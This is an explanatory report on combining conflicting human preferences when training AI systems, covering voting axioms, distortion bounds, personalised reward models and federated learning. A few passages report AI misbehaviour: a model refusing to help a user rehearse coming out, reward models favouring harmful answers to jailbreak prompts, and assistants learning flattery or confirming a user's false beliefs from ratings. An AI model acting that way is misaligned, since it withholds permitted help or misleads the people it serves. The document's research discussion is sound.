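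Shirali and colleagues looked for these effects in survey data. In one Pew survey, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, on a four-point scale from very likely to not at all likely. The researchers estimated utilities for Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party. The Borda count ranked the third option first, although it was each group's second or third choice. Average utility ranked "not at all likely" first. Moving a fifth of the pool from some options to others changed the Borda winner. Other Pew questions gave similar discrepancies. However, the researchers inferred the utilities from each group's percentages, so the averages rely on a model of how people answer surveys.

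Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful of two responses and others the less harmful one. They trained models on each group's choices separately and on both together, without marking in the combined data which standard applied. They tested whether each model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, and how often on ordinary prompts it gave the higher score to the response people had found more helpful.

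| Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Picked the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness choices | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness choices | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The disagreement here came from different instructions rather than different values, but pooling treats both the same way. The combined model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but lost much of the protection against harm, and nobody had chosen that trade-off.

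Pooling doesn't always go wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, apart from some unusual distributions, the Borda count and average utility rank answers in the same order if individual deviations from the average are independent and equally spread for every answer. Ordinary lapses of attention might meet these conditions, but they don't hold when one answer divides people more than its rivals do.

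### The voting axioms

A pooled model can also be judged by standards other than average utility. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) uses two axioms, or basic requirements, from voting theory. Pareto optimality, which also appears in Arrow's theorem, requires the final ranking to respect unanimous preferences. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, if such a ranking exists and the model can produce it.

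A pooled model that can give any answer any score satisfies Pareto optimality, because an answer that everyone prefers to another also has the higher Borda count. It can still violate majority consistency. Real reward models don't have this freedom. They have to score answers that weren't in their training data, so they compute scores from features of the answers rather than scoring each answer separately. Ge and colleagues studied the simplest such model, a linear one, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

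A linear model fitted to pooled choices can rank an answer below one that every user likes less. Suppose that for 60% of users, each unit of brevity is worth 2 and each unit of warmth is worth −1. For the other 40%, each unit of warmth is worth 2 and each unit of brevity is worth −1. Users always choose what they prefer, and the developer has compared a plain answer only with one that is one unit briefer and one that is one unit warmer. The briefer answer wins 60% of the time and the warmer one 40%, so the fitted weights are +0.41 for brevity and −0.41 for warmth. A new answer has 0.8 more units of brevity and 1 more unit of warmth than the plain one. The larger group gains 0.6 from it and the smaller group gains 1.2, but the model scores it at −0.08, below the plain answer's score of 0.

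Ge and colleagues prove that collecting more comparisons doesn't necessarily solve this. Even when every user ranks every answer, a linear model can violate both axioms. This is roughly because training minimises the total error over all pairs, so the model can get a unanimous pair wrong if that helps it fit contested pairs better. The proof covers the Bradley–Terry model and a broad class of alternatives with convex penalties, meaning that each equal increase in an error raises the penalty by at least as much as the last.

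The obvious fix is to use only the majority's preference between each pair of answers. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers already do something similar, taking a majority vote among annotators before training. With unrestricted scores, this ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, a method known as the Copeland rule. Ge and colleagues show that a linear model can satisfy majority consistency this way, but any linear method using only majority preferences must sometimes violate Pareto optimality.

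They therefore designed a rule, Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, that satisfies both axioms. The rule allows only rankings that a linear model can produce and that agree with every unanimous preference. From these, it selects the ranking whose top answer has the most majority wins, then fills each later place the same way. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a more practical algorithm, which violated both axioms less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model on synthetic and real preference data.

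Large reward models learn their features as well as the weights, so they are more flexible than the models in these proofs. A developer should also be cautious about adopting majority consistency. In the 60/40 example, it requires A to come first, which is a mistake by the standard of average utility. The developer has to choose between the two standards whenever a majority has mild preferences and a minority has strong enough opposing ones. Pareto optimality is much easier to defend, since a method that violates it makes everyone worse off.

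### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how large the loss of average utility can get. They measured it by distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best average utility, and a distortion of 3 means it achieves only a third of that in the worst case.

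In their model, every utility lies between 0 and 1, and each user's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model in which β measures how sharply choices respond to utilities. The 60/40 example fits this model with β = 5. The larger group values A at 0.4 and B at 0, and the smaller group values A at 0 and B at 1. A's average utility is 0.24 and B's is 0.40, so choosing A gives a ratio of 1.67. The ratio depends on where each person's utility scale has its zero, which choices can't reveal. If the larger group valued A at 1 and B at 0.6, its choices would be the same, but the ratio would fall to 1.27.

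The main results use one quantity:

$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

D is the slope of the logistic curve at zero divided by the slope of a straight line from that point to the point on the curve where the gap is β, so it measures how much the curve flattens. D is 2.53 for β = 5 and about β/2 for large β.

No method can guarantee a distortion below D if there are many possible answers and each user makes one comparison. Suppose that β is 5 and that one user in five values a special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining users value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The special answer then wins almost exactly half its comparisons, and a tiny change in the size of the groups makes it exactly half. Comparisons between any two other answers also split evenly, because each user values those answers equally. The data therefore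 can't reveal which answer is special, even though its average utility is 0.20 and the others' is 0.08.

The pooled model's guarantee is weaker. If training can move the assistant to whichever answer scores highest, the distortion is at most D², or 6.4 for β = 5, and for large β it can be at least about β. The proof of the upper limit encloses the logistic curve between two straight lines, which turns a statement about win rates into one about average utilities but multiplies the bound by D. The proof for the Borda count uses this step twice, which gives D².

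These limits are in some ways encouraging, because in older work on voting, which assumes people always choose what they prefer, the Borda count's distortion has no limit. Random choices help because someone with a weak preference sometimes picks the other answer, so the percentage of people choosing each answer gives some information about how strong their preferences are.

An alternative method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee, D. It looks for a mixture of answers that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other mixture, rather than giving answers scores. That includes the mixture with the highest average utility, so the straight-line argument is needed only once. This is still only a worst-case guarantee. In the 60/40 example, A wins 53.1% of comparisons, so Nash learning chooses A too.

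### The dispute over RLHF

Developers usually limit how far training can move an assistant from its starting version, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify the difference between two probability distributions. This limit can make RLHF's distortion worse. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can then grow exponentially with β, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee of D.

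The proof uses three answers, a, b and c. Almost every comparison in the data involves c, but the starting assistant almost never gives c and splits its answers between a and b. In an example with β = 10, one user in 5,000 values b at 1 and the other two answers at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b wins 0.0245% of the time and a only 0.0223%, because b's few supporters almost always choose it over c. If c appears tens of thousands of times as often as the others, these win rates determine the scores, and b scores higher than a. Training can't make the assistant give c often enough to matter, so it moves the assistant towards b. But the average utility of a is 0.1, 500 times that of b, which is 0.0002. With β = 5, a similar population gives a ratio of about 8.

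*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, ICML 2026) replied that RLHF is "a decent utilitarian aligner". Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, and the reply narrows the earlier result rather than refuting it. It attributes the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers in the comparison data and those the starting assistant gives. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the data and its frequency in the starting assistant's output is at most B. For RLHF with clipped rewards, which keep scores from becoming too extreme, and a representative strength of the limit on training, distortion then grows in proportion to βB, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. If the two sets of answers match, distortion is proportional to β, and no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

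The two papers differ mainly in what they assume about the data. If no answer is more than ten times as common in one set as in the other, B is about 2.3. In the example with a, b and c, B is enormous. The claim in the paper's plain-language summary that, with matching data, RLHF can be "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model" goes further than the mathematics, because a loss proportional to β can still be severalfold when people's choices are consistent.

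The reply is fairly good news for the proposal to learn from users, because a company that collects reactions to its assistant's own recent answers will have data that roughly match what the assistant says. Old logs, or conversations with another company's model, will match less well. Gölz and colleagues also show that RLHF's distortion can be unbounded if the two answers in each comparison are not drawn independently. They raise this as a concern for Chatbot Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often.

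Both papers prove results about the worst possible population. These results don't show how much average utility real users lose, and measuring that loss would require knowing the users' utilities.

### The sign estimator

Since anonymous choices don't contain enough information to recover average utility in general, a better method has to assume something about how people differ. *The Sign Estimator* assumes that for any two answers, the utility gap between them varies symmetrically across people around the average gap. For every person whose gap is 3 units above the average, there is another whose gap is 3 units below it.

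Under this assumption, the answer with the higher average utility always gets the majority of choices. If the average gap in utility is zero, every person who leans one way has a counterpart who leans equally far the other way, and the choices split evenly. If the average gap rises while the spread stays the same, everyone becomes more likely to choose the first answer, so its share goes above half. The percentage may still be a misleading guide to the size of the average gap.

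The sign estimator therefore ignores the size of the score gaps and tries to match only the direction of people's choices. It looks for the utility function u that minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}(u) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[(2Y-1)\,\operatorname{sign}\big(u(X_1)-u(X_2)\big)\Big]$$

Y is 1 if the user chose answer X₁ and 0 if they chose X₂. Each choice contributes −1 if u ranks the two answers as the user did, and +1 if it ranks them the other way. With unlimited data and symmetric differences, the result ranks answers by their average utility.

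The 60/40 example does not satisfy the assumption. The average gap is −0.8, so the larger group's gap of +2 is 2.8 above the average, and the smaller group's gap of −5 is 4.2 below it. A gets 53.1% of the choices, so the sign estimator ranks it first, as the Bradley–Terry model does. With only two answers, the methods always agree, because both rank first the answer that gets more than half the choices.

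They can differ when a model has to use the same features for many answers. Suppose every user values a link to a source at 1. Half of users value a joke at 2, and the other half value it at −6, so a joke is worth −2 on average and an answer with both features is worth −1. These differences are symmetric. The developer collects equal numbers of comparisons between a plain answer and each of three alternatives:

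| Added to the plain answer | Average utility | Share of choices | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | +1 | 73% | +0.69 |
| Joke | −2 | 44% | −0.51 |
| Link and joke | −1 | 48% | +0.18 |

Because users disagree about jokes, their overall dislike of jokes looks mild in the votes, while their agreement about links lets the vote on links show the full strength of their preference. The Bradley–Terry model fits all three percentages with one weight for links and one for jokes, and as a result it scores the answer with both higher than the plain one. The sign estimator only has to match which answer got more votes in each of the three comparisons, and any positive weight for links with a larger negative weight for jokes does that.

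To test the method, the researchers used 200 "digital twins", simulated people based on real Americans' answers to about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each twin was to prefer one answer to another, for 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted a utility function to each twin and treated the average of these functions as the truth. They then generated up to 200,000 individual choices and gave each method only those choices. The standard method ranked about 12% of pairs differently from the average, and the sign estimator about 8%. The angle between the estimated and true feature weights was 63° with the standard method and 41° with the sign estimator, where 0° is a perfect match. The sign estimator also did better than a method that sorted users into two, three or five groups, even though that method was also given information about which choices came from the same person.

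The twins' differences were not exactly symmetric, so the method can tolerate some asymmetry. But simulated people may disagree less, or in simpler ways, than real ones. The ICML 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator* adds tests on real human feedback, where the method also predicted preferences more accurately than the standard approach. Predicting choices is easier to test than recovering average utility, because nobody knows the true average for real users.

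The method also needs more data than many standard estimators. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as many comparisons, compared with four times as many for those estimators. Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard, so developers have to replace the sign function with a smooth curve and sharpen it during training. Symmetry is also least plausible where the stakes are most unequal. For example, students who need the Pell Grant gain more from reading about it than any other users would lose.

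### What the developer needs to know about users

A developer who doesn't want to assume symmetry has to learn more about who made each choice. Shirali and colleagues worked out how much different kinds of information help. They took average utility as the target because each user's zero point is arbitrary, and only a weighted sum gives a ranking that doesn't depend on it. They weighted users equally because that seemed the natural choice.

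They start from the result that no method can learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous choices alone. One of their proofs dilutes the population. Applied to the 60/40 example, it makes everyone's preferences ten times as strong and adds enough indifferent people to make up 90% of the population. Now 6% prefer A by 20, 4% prefer B by 50, and the rest choose at random. The average gap is still −0.8, but A's share falls from 53.1% to 51%. Using a factor of 100 instead, with 99% of people indifferent, brings it to 50.1%. As the factor grows, the data become indistinguishable from coin flips, while the average utilities stay the same. Any starting population can be diluted this way, so a method that could recover the ranking by average utility would have to infer different rankings from the same data.

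A small amount of information already helps. Suppose the developer can tell that two choices came from the same user, without knowing anything else about that user. If users who choose A once tend to choose it again in similar cases, the population contains lasting differences. If their second choices are unrelated to their first, the variation is random. Pairs of choices therefore let the developer estimate the variance V of people's utility gaps, and correct the predicted share of choices:

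$$P(A \succ B) \approx \sigma(\bar{\Delta}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar{\Delta})\,V$$

Here Δ̄ is the average gap, σ is the logistic function and σ″ is its second derivative, which measures how the curve bends. Shirali and colleagues added this correction to direct preference optimization, which trains a model without a separate reward model, and found that it helped. But the correction is only an approximation, and it can be far off when disagreement is strong. In the 60/40 example, the average gap alone gives a prediction that A will get 31% of choices. The variance is 11.8, and adding the correction raises the prediction to 79%. The true figure is 53%, so the corrected prediction is too high by about as much as the uncorrected one was too low.

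The developer can recover the average utility exactly if every type of user judges every pair of answers. For such a dataset, Shirali and colleagues give a training method that uses only the pairs on which all types agree. In a panel of five people in the 60/40 proportions, for example, three prefer A by 2 and two prefer B by 5. If they choose independently, the probability that all five choose A is 0.003%, and the probability that all five choose B is 0.167%. The logarithm of the ratio between these is 4 in favour of B, which is the sum of the five people's utility gaps. Dividing by five gives the exact average, 0.8.

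However, only about one panel in 590 is unanimous, so the developer discards almost all the data it has collected. Shirali and colleagues prove that any method that trains the assistant directly on people's choices must ignore the cases where the types disagree if it is to be certain of reaching the right answer with enough data. To use those cases, the developer has to train a separate reward model for each type of user and average the results, which takes more computation and storage and requires knowing which users belong to which type.

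## Keeping several preferences instead of one

Keeping several estimates means collecting more data and running more models, so it is worthwhile only if people disagree a good deal about what AI should say.

### How much people disagree, and about what

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries for PRISM, an early dataset described in *The PRISM Alignment Project*. In late 2023, nearly all of them talked to language models from a pool of 21. They chose their own subjects, but the researchers asked them to have some conversations about their values and some about issues that divide their community. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

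Participants first rated the importance of various qualities in an assistant on a scale from 0 to 100. They largely agreed on the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness, which averaged between 86 and 89 with little spread. They disagreed more about how important it was for the assistant to reflect their own values. Those ratings averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26.

Kirk and colleagues then ranked the models by participants' scores, varying which participants and conversations they included. Different random samples of 100 people produced different rankings, especially in the middle. Zephyr-7b did well in controversial conversations and much worse in unguided ones. Mistral-7b rose seven places when only people born in Africa were included. Some of the regional differences in rank are probably due to chance, because the researchers included any region with at least 20 participants.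 Person, topic and culture all seem to matter, but these comparisons don't show how much of the variation each accounts for. Length, formatting and refusals together explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* analyses the instructions that the same 1,500 people wrote for an ideal AI. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of them, and no other value in more than 23%. Even truthfulness meant different things, since some people wanted expert consensus and others wanted unpopular views. A missing request isn't an objection, because participants wrote only a few sentences. Open conflict was less common:

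| Subject | Participants who mentioned it | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like behaviour | 15% | 57% | 33% |
| Guardrails, such as refusals | 11% | 65% | 23% |

The last two columns show percentages of the participants who mentioned the subject, and the rest had mixed feelings. Men were 12.5 percentage points less likely to ask for warmth and friendliness, and Latin American participants were 13.3 points less likely to ask for truthfulness. These comparisons were exploratory, and the two people who coded a sample of the instructions agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.49).

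PRISM's participants could rate only the answers that models gave, which may have been very similar. To test this, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose one of four answers to each. For most requests, the answers differed in how traditional or secular they were, or in how much they stressed security over self-expression. For instance, one answer to a grieving person might mention the support of their faith, while another might say only that healing takes time.

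In all five countries the typical person was near the middle, but many were well to either side. The 21 models in this study nearly always gave secular, self-expressive answers in English, and Zhang and colleagues calculate that the models matched 41% of people's preferences. That figure is rough because each person's position was estimated from about 14 requests across both value scales, so part of the spread is chance. The researchers also picked answers that differed in values, which would make disagreement easier to see than in ordinary use.

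The finding about the models matters more for a company that learns from its own users, because users can't choose an answer that the assistant never gives. When a model wrote four answers in the usual way, the four included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. Models fine-tuned on choices among these more varied answers moved towards whichever values the researchers had selected, winning roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons with the original model, while models fine-tuned on choices among ordinary answers hardly moved. An AI judge made the choices and scored the results in this test.

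Meta used the same technique to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM, and at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers can therefore see how individuals differ and how people disagree about the same question.

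### A spread of utilities for each answer

The smallest change to the pooled model is to estimate a range of utilities for each answer instead of one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed that pooling amounts to a Borda count, proposed this as a way to detect disagreement. In one version, each answer has a mean utility μ and a standard deviation σ, and the chance of someone choosing A over B is:

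$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 50% when the means are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. An answer that divides people loses fairly often to poor answers and beats good ones fairly often, so the model gives it a large σ. The method needs only one choice per user and no record of who made it.

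Suppose A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while B has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A has the higher mean, but its tenth percentile is about −1.6, compared with about 0.1 for B. A developer who wants to avoid answers that some users hate would therefore choose B. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that this kind of cautious scoring made a reward model less likely to favour harmful answers to jailbreak prompts.

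The spread shows that people disagree but not who wants what, so everyone still gets the same answer. The limit on anonymous choices also applies to this method, so the fitted means and spreads depend on the shape of the distribution the developer assumed.

### Groups with a reward model each

A developer who knows which choices came from the same user can sort users into groups and fit a reward model to each group. Grouping users by their choices avoids relying on demographic background, which may be a poor basis for the groups. In the PRISM dataset, only 73 of 638 possible links between a demographic group and a conversation topic were statistically significant.

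Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, fit a separate model for each group of users by alternating between two steps. First, they assign each user to the group whose model gives that user's past labels the highest probability. For example, if one model gives a user's three labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, the products are 0.336 and 0.09, so the user joins the first group. Then they refit each group's model to its members' labels, with a small weight on everyone else's to keep the smaller groups' models stable, and repeat both steps.

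The 30 users were simulated, and each labeled 50 or 100 simulated robot movements as good or bad. With five groups, the method scored 0.54 on a measure of how cleanly the groups separate, where 1 is the maximum, and the best alternative scored 0.27. When the labels contained no errors, robots trained for three or five groups also served users better on average than a robot trained on pooled labels or robots trained for each user separately. Fifty labels were enough to find users with similar preferences, though too few to determine any one user's preferences precisely.

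The gain was much smaller with real people. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, sorted 21 annotators of Reddit summaries into two groups. The groups' models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices correctly, compared with 52.1% for a single model and 50% for guessing. All three models did so little better than guessing that the experiment is weak evidence for or against grouping users. The dataset averages nearly 2,000 training examples per annotator, far more than most people will ever give an assistant, so a lack of data doesn't explain the poor results.

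Each group's model is still a pooled estimate, so it has the same faults on a smaller scale. A user whose preferences fit none of the groups gets the model for the nearest one.

### Adapting to a new person from a few choices

Instead of assigning a person to a group, a developer can treat them as a mixture of tastes that many people share. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) describes a person's reward function as a weighted sum of base functions common to all users:

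$$r_i(x) = \sum_k w_{ik}\, r_k(x)$$

If one base function measures brevity and another measures caution, learning Ana's preferences means estimating two weights rather than a whole reward model. Training on many users supplies good starting weights, and Ana's own feedback then adjusts them. But if she cares about something that no base function captures, the weights can't represent it, however much feedback she gives.

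The model in Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, takes some of a person's past choices as input and predicts the next one without retraining. The paper proves that a simple version of the model must get some new people's preferences wrong, even with unlimited data. The logistic curve flattens strong preferences, and the model corrects for this with one fixed linear correction, which can't suit everybody. The introduction also calls the task impossible for more expressive models, but the proof doesn't cover them. If someone's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the relevant features are known, ordinary logistic regression will recover that person's weights from enough choices.

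Their remedy is to record how long people take to choose. In a standard model of decision-making, a person leans further towards one option until they reach a threshold, so strong preferences produce fast decisions. If z is 1 when the person chooses A and −1 when they choose B, and t is the response time, then on average:

$$u(A)-u(B) = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathbb{E}[t]}$$

With a utility gap of 1, z averages 0.46 and t averages 0.23 in the model's units. With a gap of 4, they average 0.96 and 0.12. The choices become only about twice as one-sided, but dividing by the time recovers the fourfold difference. Sun and colleagues tested the idea with GPT-2, a small language model:

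| People whose choices it predicted | Choices only | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, similar to those in training | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Simulated, unlike those in training | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Real and new, 4 past choices each | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| Real and new, 16 past choices each | 63.1% | 70.5% |

The real data came from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. Response times would be harder to interpret in a chat, where someone may take a minute because the answers are long or the phone rang. The theory also averages over several people with identical preferences, although the method is meant to learn about one person. The estimate mixes how much a person cares with how cautiously they decide, so response times don't provide the common scale needed to add up people's utilities.

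Past choices may be less useful as input than this approach assumes. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that reward models given a user's earlier comparisons fail to use the information about which answer the user preferred. They propose storing that information in per-user weights that the model updates during use.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Better estimates of what each group wants don't tell the developer what to do when everyone has to get the same answer. One option is to make the worst-off group as well off as possible:

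$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{g}\ U_g(\pi)$$

Here π is the assistant's behaviour and U_g is the average utility it gives group g. Sun and colleagues cite Chakraborty and colleagues, who train a compromise assistant on this principle. The developer needs enough choices from each user to tell which group that user belongs to.

In the 60/40 example, the larger group values A at 0.4 and B at 0, and the smaller group values B at 1 and A at 0. Always giving the same answer leaves one group with nothing. Giving B 29% of the time and A otherwise gives each group an expected utility of about 0.29. Always giving B would produce an average of 0.40 across all users, so protecting the worst-off group lowers the average by more than a quarter.

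An average can also hide large improvements for the worst-off users. In one of the robot tasks, average utility was 0.48 with a stripped-down version of Kim and colleagues' method and 0.58 with the full version. For the worst-off 30% of users, it rose from 0.19 to 0.48. Kim and colleagues used utility among the worst-off 30% to evaluate the method but didn't train for it directly.

The rule's main weakness is that it ignores group size. The answer in the 60/40 example would be the same if the smaller group were 1% of users, so a few people who dislike almost everything could control the assistant. The developer also has to decide who counts as a group and which group is worse off, which requires comparing people's levels of utility as well as their gains and losses.

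Broadening the group that gives feedback is a milder kind of protection. Kirk and colleagues simulated juries that chose their favourite model on behalf of a whole population. Larger and more representative juries led to better results, especially for minorities.

### Voting by lottery

Voting avoids comparing users' utilities, but a majority vote may have no winner. Suppose a third of users rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each answer then loses to one of the others by two to one. A maximal lottery handles this by choosing at random, using a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats. Nash learning is designed to find the same mixture, which in this example gives each answer a third of the time.

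*Adaptive Preference Aggregation* (Heymann, 2025) builds on a procedure that finds this lottery with an urn of balls, each labelled with an answer. In each round, a random user chooses between the answers on two balls drawn from the urn. The losing ball is relabelled to match the winner, and both go back in the urn. Occasionally, a ball is relabelled at random so that no answer disappears for good. Under some technical conditions, the average contents of the urn approach the maximal lottery.

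Heymann's version replaces the urn with a neural network that reads whatever the developer knows about a user and produces a mixture for people like them. Formally, it looks for the policy π that does best against its strongest rival π′:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi'}\ P\big(\pi(\phi(u)) \succeq_u \pi'(\phi(u))\big)$$

Here φ(u) is the information about user u, and the expression in brackets means that u likes the first policy's answer at least as much as the second's. A user can contribute a single comparison. The method draws successful answers more often, so it asks few questions about poor ones.

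In Heymann's tests, the method won 50% of its contests against exact maximal lotteries, the best possible result, and between 62% and 78% against Borda winners. But the users were points on a plane who preferred the nearest item on a fixed list, whereas an assistant can write an unlimited number of answers. When preferences formed a cycle, the mixture kept oscillating, and Heymann had to train another network to average it out. The method also ignores how strongly people prefer one option to another.

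### An agent for each person

A more radical proposal is to give every person an agent that learns only that person's values. *Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2026) describes a model that imitates one user's personality, values and preferences. It would keep updating its weights as the user corrected it, and screen messages for scams. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, has founded a company to pursue the idea.

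Estimating one person's values is easier in an important respect than estimating humanity's average values, because the agent can ask the person directly. For example, if it doesn't know whether a tenant would rather settle with her landlord or go to court, it can ask her. Gwern argues that frequent checks like this could make an agent more than 99% autonomous without solving the wider problem of aligning AI.

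Agents that serve different people will still come into conflict. Krier (2025), in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, suggests that they could bargain on their owners' behalf. The title refers to the Coase theorem, which predicts that people will bargain their way to an efficient outcome under any legal rule if bargaining costs nothing.

Suppose the tenant wants to leave a month early, which is worth £500 to her and would cost her landlord £300. If the lease binds her, her agent can offer him £400 to release her. If the law lets her go, he would have to pay her more than £500 to stay, which isn't worth it to him. She leaves either way, and the rule only affects who bears the cost. People seldom negotiate over such things because it takes time and effort, but software agents might do it with very little of either.

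Bargaining also shows what people will give up to get their way, which a log of choices doesn't. In the 60/40 example, the smaller group could pay the larger one to accept B. But money isn't a common scale for utility either, because a rich tenant can offer £500 for a small convenience, while a poor one may be unable to offer it for something she badly needs. A reader commenting on Krier's essay at the Cosmos Institute added that a world of contracts for everything might favour people with better agents, who would tend to be the rich.

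Agents that negotiate cheaply may still fail to reach agreement. Barry, Hatfield and Kominers argue in *Coasean Keep-away* that bargaining costs can be high even without obvious obstacles such as many parties or difficulty communicating. Agents also need a starting point, since somebody has to decide whether the lease binds the tenant before her agent can determine what it is buying.

### What still needs a common decision

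Personalisation works best for choices that affect only the user, such as tone, length, and whether a message of comfort mentions God. It could also remove much of the disagreement over human-like behaviour between people who want a friendly assistant and people who find that creepy. In PRISM, 12% of participants asked for adaptation to the person or situation, and only 1% said they didn't want personalisation.

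Refusals are harder because some requests affect mainly the user and others could harm someone else. One PRISM participant complained that a model had refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. Relaxing the rule for that user would affect hardly anyone else. But if the tenant asks for a forged cleaning receipt, her settings can't determine the response, because the forgery would harm her landlord, who had no part in choosing them. People who want guardrails and people who object to them therefore need a shared rule for requests like hers.

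People also have to decide together on the default for new users and the limits of customisation. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* discusses one proposal, "personalisation within bounds", under which people can adjust a model as long as they respect certain community rules. Writing those rules raises all the problems of combining preferences again, though for a much smaller set of questions.

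### Entrenched views and lost minorities

A model trained on one person's reactions may simply confirm what that person already thinks. In PRISM, a user who asked whether Covid vaccines were safe dismissed the accurate answers as propaganda. A pooled reward model would give that reaction very little weight, but training on a personal one might lead the assistant to stop giving that user accurate answers.

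Defenders of personal models can reply that pooling is also harmful, because a minority with settled preferences loses every time. Pooling can also entrench views, once the assistant stops offering answers that only a minority likes. It doesn't protect people from flattery either, because so many users enjoy being flattered.

The objection is convincing about facts, because disliking an answer is no evidence that it is false. The reply is stronger on tone and personal values, where the developer needs to know what a person dislikes. A personal model could reasonably learn how someone likes to discuss vaccines, but it shouldn't learn from their ratings whether vaccines are safe.

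An agent could learn from its owner's stated preferences as well as their ratings. When asked what they wanted from AI, 18% of PRISM's participants said it shouldn't be biased or try to influence them, and 10% asked for a range of sources or viewpoints. An agent that followed those instructions would sometimes have to give its owner an answer they would rate poorly.

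## Pooling feedback across devices without collecting the conversations

Many of the methods for handling disagreement require linking each person's choices, and some of the best evidence is in what people write. A company that keeps both has a file on every user, which for the tenant would include her rent, her address and her quarrel with her landlord. Federated learning avoids gathering such files. *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes it as a way for many devices or organisations to train a shared model while the data stay where they are.

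### One round of training

Suppose a server holds a small reward model that scores answers by features such as whether they quote a source. One round of training has four steps:

1. The server picks some of the available phones and sends them the current model.
2. Each phone adjusts the model for a few steps to fit its owner's choices and corrections.
3. Each phone sends back the change in the model's weights, called an update, and nothing else.
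4. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the model and sends the new version out in the next round.

The usual rule, federated averaging, weights each phone's update Δ by the number of comparisons n behind it:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \sum_i \frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}\,\Delta_i$$

Say the tenant's phone holds 20 comparisons and raises the weight on quoting sources by 0.6. Ana's phone holds 10 and raises it by 0.2, and Ben's holds 10 and lowers it by 0.2. The usual rule averages these changes in proportion to the number of comparisons on each phone, so people who leave more feedback have more influence. The result is an increase of 0.3, whereas counting each person equally would give 0.2.

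Updating every weight in a model with 7 billion weights produces an update of about 28 GB, at four bytes per weight, so developers usually freeze the model and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights. *Vision Paper* (Jiang, Liu and Sarkar, 2026) gives two conflicting figures for the size of the update with an adapter, for a model of this size. One is 670 MB per round, and the other is a 2,000-fold reduction, which would be 14 MB. An update of 14 MB is realistic for a phone, while 670 MB suits organisations with fast connections.

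### What secure aggregation hides

An update depends on the user's conversations, so it can reveal something about them. If the tenant's phone sends +0.6, the server's operator can tell that she likes answers that quote sources. Updates to larger models can reveal more. A language model has a row of weights for each word, and if training adjusts those rows, the update can show which words appeared in her conversations.

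Secure aggregation lets the server learn the total of the updates without seeing any single one. In the best-known version, which Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number. One phone adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. In the example, each phone first multiplies its change by its number of comparisons:

| Phone | True value | Random numbers | What the server receives |
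|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | 12 | +50, +30 | 92 |
| Ana | 2 | −50, +70 | 22 |
| Ben | −2 | −30, −70 | −102 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Dividing 12 by the 40 comparisons gives 0.3, as before. Real systems draw the random numbers from a much larger range and can recover if a phone loses its connection halfway.

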